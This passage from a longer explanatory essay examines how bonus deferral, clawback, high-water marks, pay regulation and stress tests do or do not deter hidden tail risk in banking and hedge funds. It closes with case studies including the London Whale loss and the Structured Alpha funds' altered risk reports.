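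Deferral can also change how people behave while they wait for the money. In the model in Leisen's *Does bonus deferral reduce risk-taking?*, deferral increases risk-taking whenever the value of the assets is very high or very low. When the value is very low, a trader who expects to forfeit the bonus has little to lose from a gamble that might save it. Between those extremes, the effect depends on the details of the deferral.

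### Fees on profits that later disappeared

Hedge funds already have a partial remedy called the high-water mark, which lets a manager earn a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Suppose a fund grows from $100 million to $120 million and the manager takes 20% of the gain, $4 million, as a performance fee. If the fund then falls back to $100 million, the investors get no refund, but they owe no further performance fee until it passes $120 million again. In effect, they hold a $4 million credit against future fees, which they lose if they leave or the fund closes.

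*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, by the economists Igor Makarov and Guillaume Plantin, examines in theory how well a performance fee with a high-water mark works. The fee gives the manager no reason to take worthless gambles if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to the fund's results. If they do, the fee no longer removes that incentive in general.

Investors respond strongly to results. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) estimates the fees that nearly 6,000 hedge funds charged between 1995 and 2016. The average contract gave managers 19.0% of profits, but the funds made $228.2 billion in total before fees, and investors paid $113.3 billion of that, or 49.6%, in performance fees. After management fees as well, investors kept 36 cents of every dollar the funds earned above the risk-free rate.

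About half of the increase from 19.0% to 49.6% arises because investors owe fees to the funds that make money and get nothing back from the funds that lose it. In 2008, the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees. The lack of refunds raises the rate to 34.5%. Credits that investors lost by withdrawing after a fall add another 8.4 percentage points, and credits that disappeared when funds closed add 5.4. The small remainder comes from funds that were still below an earlier peak at the end of the period.

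In a 2021 revision, Ben-David and colleagues report that even funds that lost money over their whole lives collected performance fees of about 0.8% of assets a year. The same calculation for about 3,000 private equity funds, which buy whole companies and usually have a similar 20% contract, gave an effective rate of only about 22%. The comparison shows that a 20% contract need not lead to an effective rate of 50%. Much of the difference is probably because private equity investors generally can't withdraw after a bad year and managers typically take their share when they sell the companies.

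The study shows that managers often keep fees on gains that later disappear, which Oz's plan depends on. It also shows that the high-water mark gives little protection in practice, because investors and managers both tend to give up on a fund when the credit is most valuable. It doesn't prove that the hedge funds were hiding tail risk, since ordinary ups and downs would produce the same effect. The fees are also estimates, because funds report their returns only after deducting them.

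### Contracts that don't reward gambling

A contract that doesn't reward gambling is fairly easy to write. Suppose the manager gets 2% of whatever the fund is worth after ten years and nothing else. Fair bets don't change the fund's average value, so they don't change the manager's average pay. More generally, a gain should never raise pay by more than an equal loss lowers it. *Optimal contracts with a risk‐taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) works out the best contract for someone who can freely add risk to the results. For a risk-neutral manager, that contract is a straight line, so the manager's share is the same at every level of performance.

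Such a contract solves much of the alignment problem, but it does not keep out unskilled managers, who will accept 2% of the fund for holding Treasury bills. It also stops working if the manager collects the 2% every year and a good record brings in new money, because that restores the incentive to fake a good record.

Makarov and Plantin's model is about this second difficulty. Investors estimate a manager's skill from her returns and give her more money when the estimate rises. She can secretly add trades that earn nothing on average, with any pattern of gains and losses she likes. If contracts are short, she will gamble whenever she would gain more from a rise in her reputation than she would lose from an equal fall. This is more likely if skill earns a high return for the risk involved and works as well on a large fund as on a small one. It is also more likely if she is impatient, because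 she can mislead investors only for a time. Managers whose returns were excellent at first and then disappointing are especially tempted.

Makarov and Plantin derive the fund manager's choice of tail risk rather than assume it. In a simplified version of their model, her best way to gamble is to sell insurance against disasters and add random noise to the premiums so that investors can't work out what she is doing.

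Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract that relies on gambling having only a temporary effect on a manager's reputation. Investors promise her a payment whose amount and date both change with her cumulative results. The contract delays her pay so that she gains nothing from a gamble whose effect on her reputation will wear off. The promise must always be worth at least as much as she could earn elsewhere, or she would demand a new contract. Makarov and Plantin see this as theoretical support for deferral with clawback, but with a waiting period that depends on the manager's record instead of being the same for everyone.

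But a hidden risk can take a very long time to produce the loss that exposes it. According to Foster and Young's table, a manager who fakes 3% a year has a 55% chance of lasting twenty years, most of a career, without that loss. The contract looks more practical for managers who fake large returns or whose hidden losses are more common.

Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, starts from a simple contract that would work well if managers could pay investors back after a loss. Since they often can't, he adjusts their pay over time so that it stays close to what that contract would have paid. The contract's guarantees hold however returns behave, which helps when nobody knows the chance of a crash. The drawback is presumably that investors can recover an overpayment only from the manager's later pay, and after a crash like Oz's there may be no later pay.

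### Does tax change the answer?

Matsushima (2010), in *Incentives in Hedge Funds*, found that the escrow argument depends on there being no capital gains tax, because Foster and Young's two conditions are not identical when there is one. A skilled manager who puts money in escrow gives up the high return she could have earned on it herself. A tax on that return reduces what she gives up, but it doesn't help an unskilled manager, who had no extra return to lose.

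In the earlier example, the fee was $10 million and the deposit $29 million. With a 20% tax on her extra gains, the skilled manager gives up only $8 million, so she is $2 million better off if she runs the fund. The unskilled manager still only breaks even, and a slightly larger deposit would keep him out without deterring her. (The $10 million has to be what remains of the fee after income tax, which both managers pay.)

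Matsushima also considered managers who invest their own money alongside their clients' instead of leaving it in escrow. For an unskilled manager, this stake is a fair bet without tax, but a tax on the winnings makes it lose money on average. A large enough stake can then keep unskilled managers out without any penalty.

The best contract in this model makes the manager share losses and gains equally after tax. Matsushima also recommends taxing managers' fees at a higher rate than capital gains, and notes that governments usually do the opposite.

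This is a valid but fragile answer to the theorem. It applies to a single period in which a skilled manager is certain to earn an extra return, and Matsushima acknowledges that a longer contract would need further safeguards. The manager still has to find the $29 million. The effect also depends on skilled managers paying the tax on their own investments, so it weakens the better they are at avoiding it.

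### When shareholders want the risk

In the cases discussed so far, the people writing the contract wanted less hidden tail risk. A bank's shareholders may want more of it, especially if lenders expect a government rescue and so lend at low interest rates however risky the bank is. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models how such shareholders respond when a regulator forces them to defer bonuses.

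In the model, a bank manager decides at the start how carefully to manage risk, and nobody else can see her choice. Being careful takes effort, but it makes the bank less likely to fail at any later date. Until the bank fails, its income looks the same whether she was careful or careless. Shareholders therefore promise her a bonus if the bank is still in business on a certain date. A later date gives them better information about how careful she was, but she is impatient, so waiting makes the bonus worth less to her.

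A rule that delays the bonus does not necessarily make her more careful. Even if nothing else in the contract changes, the effect is uncertain, because a delay makes the bonus a better test of care but also a smaller reward. Shareholders can also change the rest of the contract, by offering a larger bonus or a higher salary, and still get whatever level of care they want. The rule matters only because it makes some contracts more expensive for them, as a tax would. It makes the bank safer if it adds more to what shareholders must pay for careless management than to what they must pay for careful management.

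A moderate minimum delay in pay reliably increases the manager's care when she has good job offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much her total pay must be worth, so shareholders get more care from her by paying her later. Suppose they would pay her after three years for the level of care they now want, and after four years for a higher level. A minimum delay of three and a half years makes the first contract more expensive and doesn't affect the second, so the shareholders have a reason to seek more care.

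If she has no such offers, shareholders can also get more care by increasing the bonus. The effect of the rule then depends on how quickly a bank's survival reveals its manager's care. In the simplest version, a bank's chance of failing is the same every year, and the ideal delay in years is 1 divided by the gap between the manager's annual discount rate and the shareholders'. If the gap is 20 percentage points, shareholders will pay her after five years, however much care they want. Requiring them to wait slightly longer does not change how careful she is.

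Stringent deferral rules always reduce the manager's care in this model. Getting more care requires a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to delay. For example, if the manager's discount rate is 10 percentage points above the shareholders', delaying her bonus by four more years raises the cost of giving her the same value by about 50%. That adds $0.5 million to the cost of a $1 million bonus and $1.5 million to the cost of a $3 million bonus. When the minimum delay is long enough, shareholders save money by settling for less care.

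Adding a clawback rule for bonuses changes nothing here, because shareholders who have to wait to pay the bonus anyway will already make it depend on the bank's survival. If the manager has good outside offers, shareholders also replace part of the bonus with salary, which the rule doesn't cover. Clawing back salary too would prevent this substitution.

Hoffmann and colleagues therefore think regulators should begin with capital requirements, which make shareholders fund more of the bank with their own money. Shareholders with more to lose will write safer contracts themselves, and they know far more about their employees' jobs than a regulator does. Moderate deferral could then be a useful addition for staff with good offers elsewhere.

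The argument is convincing for a bank whose shareholders understand its risks and like them. It is less relevant to a bank like UBS, where the risk was hidden from the directors too. In the model, shareholders always know how much care a contract will produce. If they don't know what the bank is holding, deferral has a simpler use, which is to let the bank withhold some of the bonus money when the losses appear.

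## What do deferral and clawback rules require, and have they reduced risk-taking?

After 2008, regulators began setting how long bank staff must wait for their bonuses. The Financial Stability Board, a group of central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies, published principles for bank pay in 2009. Under rules based on these principles, a bank holds back part of each bonus for several years and pays part of it in shares. If things go wrong during the wait, the bank can cancel some or all of the unpaid part. Regulators call this cancellation malus. Clawback is harder because the bank has to recover money that the employee has already received.

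Britain went further than most countries. Its first rules, in 2010, set a minimum deferral period of three years, and a parliamentary commission later recommended up to ten years for a substantial part of pay. In 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, set a seven-year deferral period for the most senior managers, partly because a business cycle usually lasts five to seven years. Banks complained that this made it hard to recruit from abroad and from technology companies. *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper by the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks' conduct, recounts this history.

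### The UK rules since October 2025

The current UK rules took effect on 16 October 2025. They cover "material risk takers", employees whose decisions can substantially change a bank's risk. The PRA's final policy statement, *PS21/25* (2025), sets a minimum deferral period of four years for all of them, including senior managers. Banks must hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. They can pay out the deferred part gradually, starting a year after the award.

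A bank can pay a risk taker's whole bonus at once, without deferral, if their total pay is no more than £660,000 and the bonus is no more than 33% of their total pay. The regulators estimated in 2024 that this exemption would cover 29% of the risk takers at a sample of large banks, up from 21% under the previous threshold.

Under the old rules, a bank that awarded a well-paid senior manager a £1 million bonus had to hold back 60% of it, or £600,000. It could pay out a fifth of this each year from the third year to the seventh. The new rules require the bank to hold back 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the remaining £340,000, a total of £468,000. It can pay out a quarter of this each year. The table shows how much the bank could still cancel after each year's payment if it paid as fast as the rules allow.

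| Time since the award | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 year | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 years | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 years | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 years | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 years | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 years | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 years | £0 | £0 |

The longest wait has fallen from seven years to four, but the average wait for a deferred pound has halved, from five years to two and a half. The manager in the example can also receive up to £500,000 in cash at the start, compared with £200,000 before. At least half of a bonus must still be in shares or similar instruments. The old rules applied this split separately to the immediate and deferred parts, but banks can now put most of the shares in the deferred part. Senior managers also no longer have to keep their deferred shares for up to a year after receiving them, which is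 why the regulators' announcement, PRA and FCA (2025), describes the change as a cut from eight years to four.

The invented strategy described earlier, with its 1% chance of a crash each month, gives a rough idea of the deterrent effect. If the manager keeps running it and the bank cancels everything it still owes after a crash, the threat of malus reduces the expected value of the £1 million bonus by about 27% under the old rules and about 12% under the new ones. Neither reduction would be enough to make honest work pay better in the earlier example of a trader choosing between honest work and hidden tail risk.

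Clawback lasts longer than deferral. The PRA's guidance to banks, *Remuneration* (2025), gives a minimum clawback period of seven years from the award for risk takers whose bonuses are subject to deferral. A bank can extend this to at least ten years for a senior manager if it or a regulator has started an investigation. For staff exempt from deferral, the minimum is one year for a bonus paid at once and five years for any part the bank chooses to defer.

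But banks can use clawback in fewer circumstances than malus. The legal text, PRA (2025), lists three grounds for malus, the cancelling of deferred pay: misbehaviour or serious error by the employee, a serious failure of risk management, and a sharp fall in the financial results of the bank or the employee's unit. It does not list poor results alone as a ground for clawback.

This difference matters a lot for hidden tail risk. Suppose a manager honestly believes a position is safe and stays within every limit, but the position loses heavily four and a half years after the bonus. Under the old rules, the bank would still have held £360,000 of the £1 million and could have cancelled it because of the loss alone. Under the new rules, the manager has already received all of the £1 million, and the bank must find an error, misconduct or a failure of risk management before it can demand any of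 it back.

### How soon do bad decisions come to light?

The PRA chose four years partly because of its analysis of how long banks had taken to discover the harm from decisions that went wrong. About 70% of these adverse outcomes came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. One respondent to the consultation had asked for a three-year wait, arguing that most adverse outcomes occur within that time, but the PRA's figures didn't support this.

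The 70% figure overstates the strength of the new rules, because banks can pay out most of the deferred money before the four years are up. For example, a bank might award a £1 million bonus early in 2027 for work that included a harmful decision in mid-2026. If the harm comes to light in autumn 2029, it counts among the 70%, but by then the bank may have paid two of the four instalments and have only £234,000 left to cancel. Under the old rules, it would have deferred £600,000 and still held all of it. More than a fifth of the adverse outcomes in the PRA's analysis emerged in the fourth year.

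The other 30% emerged after more than four years. An independent panel that reviews the PRA's cost-benefit analysis pointed out that a draft hadn't discussed this 30%. The regulators replied that banks still have clawback, should freeze deferred pay during an investigation, and can cut a person's more recent bonuses for an older failure. These measures help, but a freeze comes too late if nobody suspects anything before the last payment, and a bank can't cut the later bonuses of someone who has left.

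The figures come from reports that large banks filed between 2018 and 2022. The PRA had to make assumptions to match different datasets, and it calls the findings indicative rather than definitive. The sample also leaves out bad decisions that nobody has discovered yet, including any from 2018, so the true share discovered within four years is probably lower than 70%.

The most serious gap in the sample is that it includes no crisis like 2008. If a banking crisis comes once every 30 years on average, a given five-year period has about an 84% chance of missing it. The consultation paper cites an estimate that credit cycles, the long swings between easy and tight lending, last eight to 30 years. The 70% is also a share of events, not of losses, so it would hardly change if a single enormous loss took ten years to appear.

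Even ordinary misconduct can take longer to surface than the new rules allow for. Between 2011 and 2017, UK banks paid fines and compensation over payment protection insurance, which they had sold to huge numbers of borrowers, many of whom didn't need it or couldn't claim on it. They had begun selling it at least a decade earlier.

### The unfinished US rule

The United States has no equivalent rule, although Congress ordered one in 2010. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required six federal agencies to jointly write rules by April 2011 against bank bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. The agencies published proposals in 2011 and 2016, and four of them reissued the 2016 version in 2024.

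According to the law firm Skadden, that proposal would have required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to defer 50% to 60% of senior executives' incentive pay and 40% to 50% of other major risk takers'. The deferral would have lasted three or four years for most annual bonuses, and less for pay that already depended on at least three years of results. Banks could have clawed back a payment for up to seven years after making it in cases of fraud, deliberate misrepresentation or seriously harmful misconduct.

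Because the law requires a joint rule, a single agency can block it by refusing to take part. The Federal Reserve and the securities regulator, the SEC, did not join the 2024 proposal. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress, "I would like to understand the problem we're solving." The agencies' leaders also disagree about what kind of rule they want. Some favour detailed requirements, while others prefer general principles that leave the details to banks, as in the agencies' 2010 guidance. Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, objected that the proposal could reach back up to 12 years. He also argued that the pay deals blamed for the 2008 crisis had become much less common.

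The FDIC withdrew its support for the proposed rule after control of its board changed, according to *FDIC withdraws proposed rules on brokered deposits, corporate governance, executive pay* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda by September 2025, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (Dunshee, 2025), a post on a blog for pay specialists. The SEC then told GAO, the congressional auditor, that it considered the matter closed for now because it couldn't act alone, although its staff were still in contact with the other agencies. In February and March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had no progress to report. The housing finance regulator was willing to resume work once all the others were. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had made no new proposal but said it was committed to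 carrying out section 956 and was still consulting the other agencies.

The United States does have a clawback rule, which the SEC adopted in 2022 under a different section of the same act, but it addresses accounting errors rather than risk-taking. If a listed company in any industry has to correct a significant error in its accounts, it must recover the part of an executive's bonus that depended on the wrong figures. Another law firm, Troutman (2024), describes the law as targeting pay "resulting from faulty financials".

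A bank can take hidden tail risk and still keep accurate accounts. Suppose it sells puts for five years, correctly reports the premiums as income, and then takes a huge loss in the sixth. It has no accounting error to correct, so its executives could keep their bonuses for all five years under this rule.

The European Union requires banks to defer bonuses for at least four years, or five for senior managers at its more significant banks. It also limits bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Britain adopted this cap as an EU member and abolished it in October 2023. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, found that the cap made little difference to most EU banks outside Britain when it took effect in 2014.

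### Testing bonuses in a laboratory

The effect of pay rules at real banks is hard to measure because regulators usually change many other rules at the same time. In a laboratory, researchers can change only the bonus. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England working paper, compared the risks participants chose under different kinds of bonus. Some received a share of any investment gain and lost nothing if the investment lost money. Others had a similar bonus with a cap or with malus.

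Both the cap and malus reduced risk-taking, but the effect was much weaker when participants had to reach a performance target to receive any bonus. We might expect this, since someone about to miss the target has no bonus to lose and may as well gamble.

The cap also seems to have reduced the effort participants put into searching for good projects, though the evidence for this was weaker. Malus had no statistically significant effect on effort. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) warned in a later blog post, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, that a cap could make banks riskier if it led bankers to screen projects less carefully.

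In 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran another experiment, with 253 participants, to test the effect of competition. People took more risk when their bonus depended on beating their peers, and the cap and malus were then much less effective. This is discouraging because employers and clients constantly compare fund managers and traders with their rivals. But participants took less risk when they received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

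Reuters journalist Huw Jones reported that the participants were university students, and professional traders might behave differently. A laboratory session also can't reproduce a loss that stays hidden for years. The experiments show that people respond to malus when they understand the risk they are taking, but risks they don't understand are harder to deter.

### Have banks become safer?

Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna's study of the UK's 2010 rules comes closest to testing deferral at real banks. It measured systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one bank spreads through the financial system. After the rules arrived, UK banks' contribution to this risk fell relative to that of other UK companies. But De Angelis and colleagues point out that the improvement disappears when UK banks are compared with banks in the EU or the United States.

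Other banks make a better comparison group than companies outside banking, because banking regulation was getting tougher everywhere after the crisis. The EU comparison is hard to interpret because EU banks were adopting similar pay rules at about the same time, so it might not show a benefit even if there was one. The US comparison is stronger evidence against the rules, because US banks had no compulsory deferral. But the United States was introducing many other reforms that could have made its banks safer for reasons unrelated to deferral, so the study doesn't settle whether deferral worked.

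Some research on US banks links quick access to pay with greater risk. De Angelis and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kolasinski and Yang, which found that financial firms whose chief executives could cash in shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into distress. A 2021 study by Bennett and colleagues found more tail risk at banks where pay depended more on short-term performance. These findings support the idea behind deferral, but they don't prove that a longer wait makes a bank safer, since a board that likes risk may choose both short-term pay and risky loans.

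The most recent evidence concerns the size of bonuses. De Angelis and colleagues used Britain's removal of its bonus cap to compare banks with and without one. They measured how UK banks changed relative to EU banks, which were still subject to a cap, after the government announced its plan in 2022 and again after regulators confirmed the change in 2023.

They found no clear increase in tail risk. Expected shortfall and value at risk, which both measure large losses, did not rise significantly relative to those of EU banks, and neither did the price of insurance against a bank's default. But UK banks borrowed more, and their shares became more sensitive to the overall stock market. Beta, which measures this sensitivity, rose by about 0.3 after the first announcement and 0.2 after the second, or 15% to 22% of its average level.

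The lack of a rise in tail risk is only mildly reassuring, because loss measures and market prices can both miss a hidden risk. De Angelis and colleagues acknowledge that tail risk may take time to appear, and they see weak signs that default insurance for UK banks has been getting more expensive since early 2025. Stricter capital rules may also explain the lack of a rise, by limiting how much risk bankers can take, whatever their bonuses. The study also can't show what deferral does, because UK banks had to defer bonuses both before and after the cap ended.

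An earlier study of the cap's introduction, by Colonnello and colleagues, found that EU banks became riskier than US banks after 2014 by several measures. De Angelis and colleagues suspect that other events caused this, since Europe was still recovering from its government debt crisis while US regulators were tightening their rules.

### Higher pay and job moves

People who have to wait longer for a bonus, and may lose it, want something in return. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, looked for this effect in confidential pay data from six major UK banks between 2014 and 2019. In 2016, the minimum wait rose from three years to five or seven for some senior staff but not for their colleagues. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups before and after the change.

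Total pay rose more for staff who had to wait longer for their deferred pay. These staff may also have received more responsibility, because new personal accountability rules came in the same year. The data don't show who was promoted. But pay also rose for affected staff who weren't covered by the accountability rules.

Banks also softened the rule by cutting back on voluntary deferral. Before 2016, some deferred more than the required share of a bonus, and this extra deferral then fell by nearly half for the affected staff. The amounts were small, averaging only about 5% of bonuses in 2015.

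The UK regulators used this paper to argue for shorter deferral periods. They wrote that long deferral seemed to have shifted pay from bonuses to salaries, which banks can't cancel after a loss. The paper only partly supports this claim. Fixed pay rose for the affected staff, but Sakalauskaite and Harris found no evidence that their ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell relative to that of their colleagues.

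The evidence for such a shift is much stronger for the bonus cap. When risk takers' bonuses came close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew about 5% faster over the next year than that of similar colleagues, with no clear slowdown in total pay. About 4% of the risk takers in the sample were that close to the limit.

Removing the cap partly reversed the shift. De Angelis and colleagues found that top managers' fixed pay fell by about 15% relative to that of their EU counterparts, while their variable pay rose by 32% and their total pay by nearly 19%. The banks' share prices didn't improve, and their return on equity fell relative to that of EU banks. A likely reason that pay rose with little benefit to shareholders is that banks began competing harder for the same people.

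Competition for staff can also weaken malus. A banker who leaves usually gives up any deferred bonus, so the new employer often offers to replace it, which is called a buy-out. If the new employer paid the replacement in cash, the banker could avoid malus by changing jobs before anyone noticed a bad decision. UK rules therefore require large banks to keep the original conditions, including malus and clawback, on a replacement bonus.

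Small banks no longer have to do this. The regulators recognised that a banker might move to a small bank to get deferred money early, but they expected little extra risk-taking, partly because the prospect of deferral should have made the banker more careful before the bonus was awarded. There is less evidence on whether long deferral drives people out of banking altogether. The regulators relied mainly on what banks told them about recruitment, and banks had an interest in shorter deferral.

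### How often do banks take money back?

There seems to be no comprehensive public count of how often banks have used clawback. The best-known case is Wells Fargo, the US bank whose staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2016 and 2017, its directors took about $135 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and the former head of its branch network, Carrie Tolstedt. Stumpf had already received only about $28 million of this. The rest was shares and options that the two executives hadn't yet collected, and cancelling those was much easier for the bank than recovering money it had already paid.

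Wells Fargo's board acted after a national scandal, when it had plenty of evidence of misconduct and politicians were demanding a response. A bank has a much weaker case against someone who took a hidden risk in good faith. It may also be reluctant to sue a former employee to recover a bonus that its own directors approved.

Even malus seldom affects senior managers. PRA staff looked at cases in which UK banks had cancelled some employees' deferred pay, and in 80% of those cases no senior manager lost anything. Since October 2025, banks have had to consider cutting the pay of managers who could reasonably be held responsible for a failure in an area they oversaw, but each bank still decides whether to make a cut.

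The PRA also expects banks to consider malus and clawback for serious failures of risk management that haven't caused a loss. In its example, employees break the bank's risk limits, but the bank hedges the position before it loses money. This part of the UK rules is the best suited to hidden tail risk because the bank can penalize employees before a crash. But the bank has to find out what its employees are holding while the results still look good.

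## Can inspecting positions reveal what returns hide?

An inspector who can see a fund's positions can find out whether it would survive a crash before one happens, by working out what each position would lose if prices fell sharply. This calculation is called a stress test. Young recommended this kind of transparency in his reply to Rajan because he thought it would work better than redesigning managers' pay.

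### A stress test on a sold put

Lo's Capital Decimation Partners, described earlier, had $10 million when it made its first trade. It sold puts on 230,000 units of the S&P 500 at $4.625 each, with a strike of 360 and the index at 387.04.

The inspector lists everything the fund owns and owes, which here means cash and the puts. The inspector then chooses a scenario, such as an overnight fall of 10%, which would take the index to about 348, and reprices each position. If the puts expired then, they would pay about $11.70 a unit, but they have three months left, in which the index could fall further. The standard option-pricing formula therefore gives a higher value, about $19.70. That is roughly $15 a unit more than the fund received for them, so the fund would have lost about $3.5 million, or 35% of its capital.

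The table repeats the calculation for other overnight falls.

| Fall in the index | New price of the put | Loss | Share of the fund's capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $6.50 | $0.4 million | 4% |
| 5% | $10.20 | $1.3 million | 13% |
| 10% | $19.70 | $3.5 million | 35% |
| 20% | $50.00 | $10.4 million | 104% |

A fall ten times as large costs the fund about 25 times as much. Real losses would probably be larger, because these figures assume traders expect the same volatility after the fall as before it. If expected volatility doubled, a 10% fall would cost the fund about 65% of its capital.

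An investor who could see only the fund's returns saw no serious loss until August 1998. The stress test would have shown the danger on the first day, without an estimate of the probability of a crash. Because it leaves out that probability, the test can't show whether the premium is high enough to justify the risk.

A stress test is also useless if nobody acts on it. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), LJM, the options firm that collapsed in February 2018, ran stress tests daily, but its managers often ignored them. The firm's risk officer had warned in 2015 that it had "not yet integrated risk control into our trading practice". LJM's written policy gave the final say on risk to its owner, who also helped manage the portfolio.

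### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Bank regulators also rely on calculations based on positions. Since 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has required banks to hold capital against trading losses. Banks could calculate the amount with their own models, which used value at risk at the 99% level.

The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that value at risk ignored any loss with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but disastrous in rare ones. In 2009 the committee added a second value-at-risk figure, calculated for stressed markets, but it also ignored those losses. The revised rules, published in 2016, replaced both figures with expected shortfall.

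Suppose a trading desk has a position that gains $1 million in 99.5% of ten-day periods and loses $100 million in the other 0.5%. Value at risk at the 99% level shows no loss. Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of periods. A fifth of those periods are crashes and the rest are ordinary gains, so expected shortfall is 0.2 × $100 million − 0.8 × $1 million, or $19.2 million. If a crash loses $200 million instead, expected shortfall rises to $39.2 million and value at risk doesn't change.

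(The level is lower than the old 99% because expected shortfall is the stricter measure. A post on Finextra, a financial technology site, expected this change before the committee had settled the final rules.)

Expected shortfall still depends on the estimated probability of a crash. If the desk's model puts that probability at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the figure drops from $19.2 million to about $1 million. The rules reduce this problem by requiring banks to measure expected shortfall under stressed conditions, but that works best if the next crisis resembles an earlier one. Banks can use the measure only for prices and rates with enough market data, and must hold separate capital against the others.

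The risk of combined positions is also hard to judge. Before the 2016 revision, banks could assume that gains in one market would offset losses in another, based on how the markets had moved before the crisis. During the crisis these offsets disappeared. The new rules limit how much banks can count such offsets when they calculate their risk.

Lo used a simple model to show why past data are a poor guide here. Two funds have unrelated returns except when a common shock hits both, in one period out of a thousand. The shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary fluctuations. Over a long record, the correlation between the funds is below 0.01, which looks like excellent diversification. In a period when the shock hits, the correlation rises to about 0.91, so the funds are likely to lose money together.

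### A sold put made of shares and cash

Anyone who saw Capital Decimation Partners' positions would immediately notice the puts. Lo therefore invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which takes the same kind of risk using only shares and borrowed cash.

The method relies on how the losses from a sold put change with the share price. When the price is far above the strike, the seller loses almost nothing if it falls by another $1. The seller loses more near the strike, and far below it loses almost $1 for every $1 fall, as an owner of the share would. A sold put therefore behaves like a shareholding that grows as the price falls. A fund can copy it by borrowing money to buy shares as the price falls and selling them as it rises, a technique traders call delta hedging.

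Lo's table, excerpted below, follows the fund's trades in one of its 500 stocks, XYZ, for 25 weeks. The trades replicate the sale of a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25.

| Week | Share price | Shares held | Value of the holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $40.00 | 7,057 | $282,281 |
| 2 | $40.25 | 5,850 | $235,456 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 | $1,204,981 |
| 6 | $37.00 | 24,320 | $899,841 |
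| 7 | $39.875 | 5,843 | $232,970 |
| 25 | $40.125 | 2,140 | $85,870 |

Most people would think a contrarian investor made these trades, buying after a fall and selling after a recovery. The investor would even seem talented, since the trades made about $67,000 in under six months, based on Lo's figures, thanks to the jump in the share price in week 7.

Suppose an inspector tests the week 0 position and asks what would happen if the share price halved overnight. The answer is a loss of about $141,000, and it is correct. But if the price instead slid gradually to $20 over the two years, the fund would keep buying all the way down. By the end it would hold about 10 million shares, bought with roughly $250 million of borrowed money, and it would have lost about $50 million. (Lenders might refuse to go that far, which would stop the buying sooner.)

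The $50 million doesn't appear in the stress test because nearly all of it comes from shares the fund hasn't bought yet. To find it, the inspector needs to know the fund's trading rule and simulate what the fund would do as prices fell. Lo concludes that investors can see every position and still miss the risk. His example also shows that a short list of simple assets doesn't rule out hidden risk, since the fund holds only shares and cash.

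### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called the trader responsible the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. He worked in the bank's chief investment office, and risk managers there could see what he held.

The office had just introduced a new value-at-risk model, which understated the danger. In its report on the loss, the bank blamed part of the problem on a spreadsheet formula error that made the model's estimates too low, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). An internal group had reviewed the model and found the spreadsheet calculation "error prone", according to the business magazine CFO. A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never automated the calculation.

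Oversight of the traders was also weak. The office's risk committee seldom met, and some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders. A new chief risk officer arrived in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions.

A correct spreadsheet might not have prevented the loss, because somebody would still have had to confront the traders about the result. But the error made a confrontation less likely, since a low risk figure gives a hesitant risk manager a good reason to stay quiet.

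### Structured Alpha

JPMorgan's risk figure was wrong, while the managers of the Structured Alpha funds changed alarming risk figures before investors saw them.

A US unit of the German insurer Allianz ran these funds, which held more than $11 billion at their peak. The funds bought and sold options to beat an index such as the S&P 500. They charged no management fee but took 30% of each quarter's return above the index. In marketing materials, the unit promised to protect investors by buying puts with strikes 10% to 25% below the market.

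The main account is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which accompanied the Allianz unit's guilty plea. From late 2015 the managers bought cheaper puts with lower strikes, and from February 2018 the strikes averaged 30% to 50% below the market. These puts were worth much less in the kind of crash the funds had promised to protect against.

The firm's risk department ran a stress test on the funds. The Department of Justice's indictment alleges that the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, told a colleague to buy enough of the cheap puts to pass it. Such puts can do well in a test that assumes an enormous crash but be almost worthless after a 20% fall.

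Investors could also ask for daily risk reports from a separate Allianz company, whose staff had no stake in the funds' performance. Its stress tests projected large losses, but Tournant and another manager altered more than 75 of the reports before passing them on. They halved one projected loss, from 30.82% to 15.41%. In another report, they changed a projected crash loss from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a digit (SEC, 2022).

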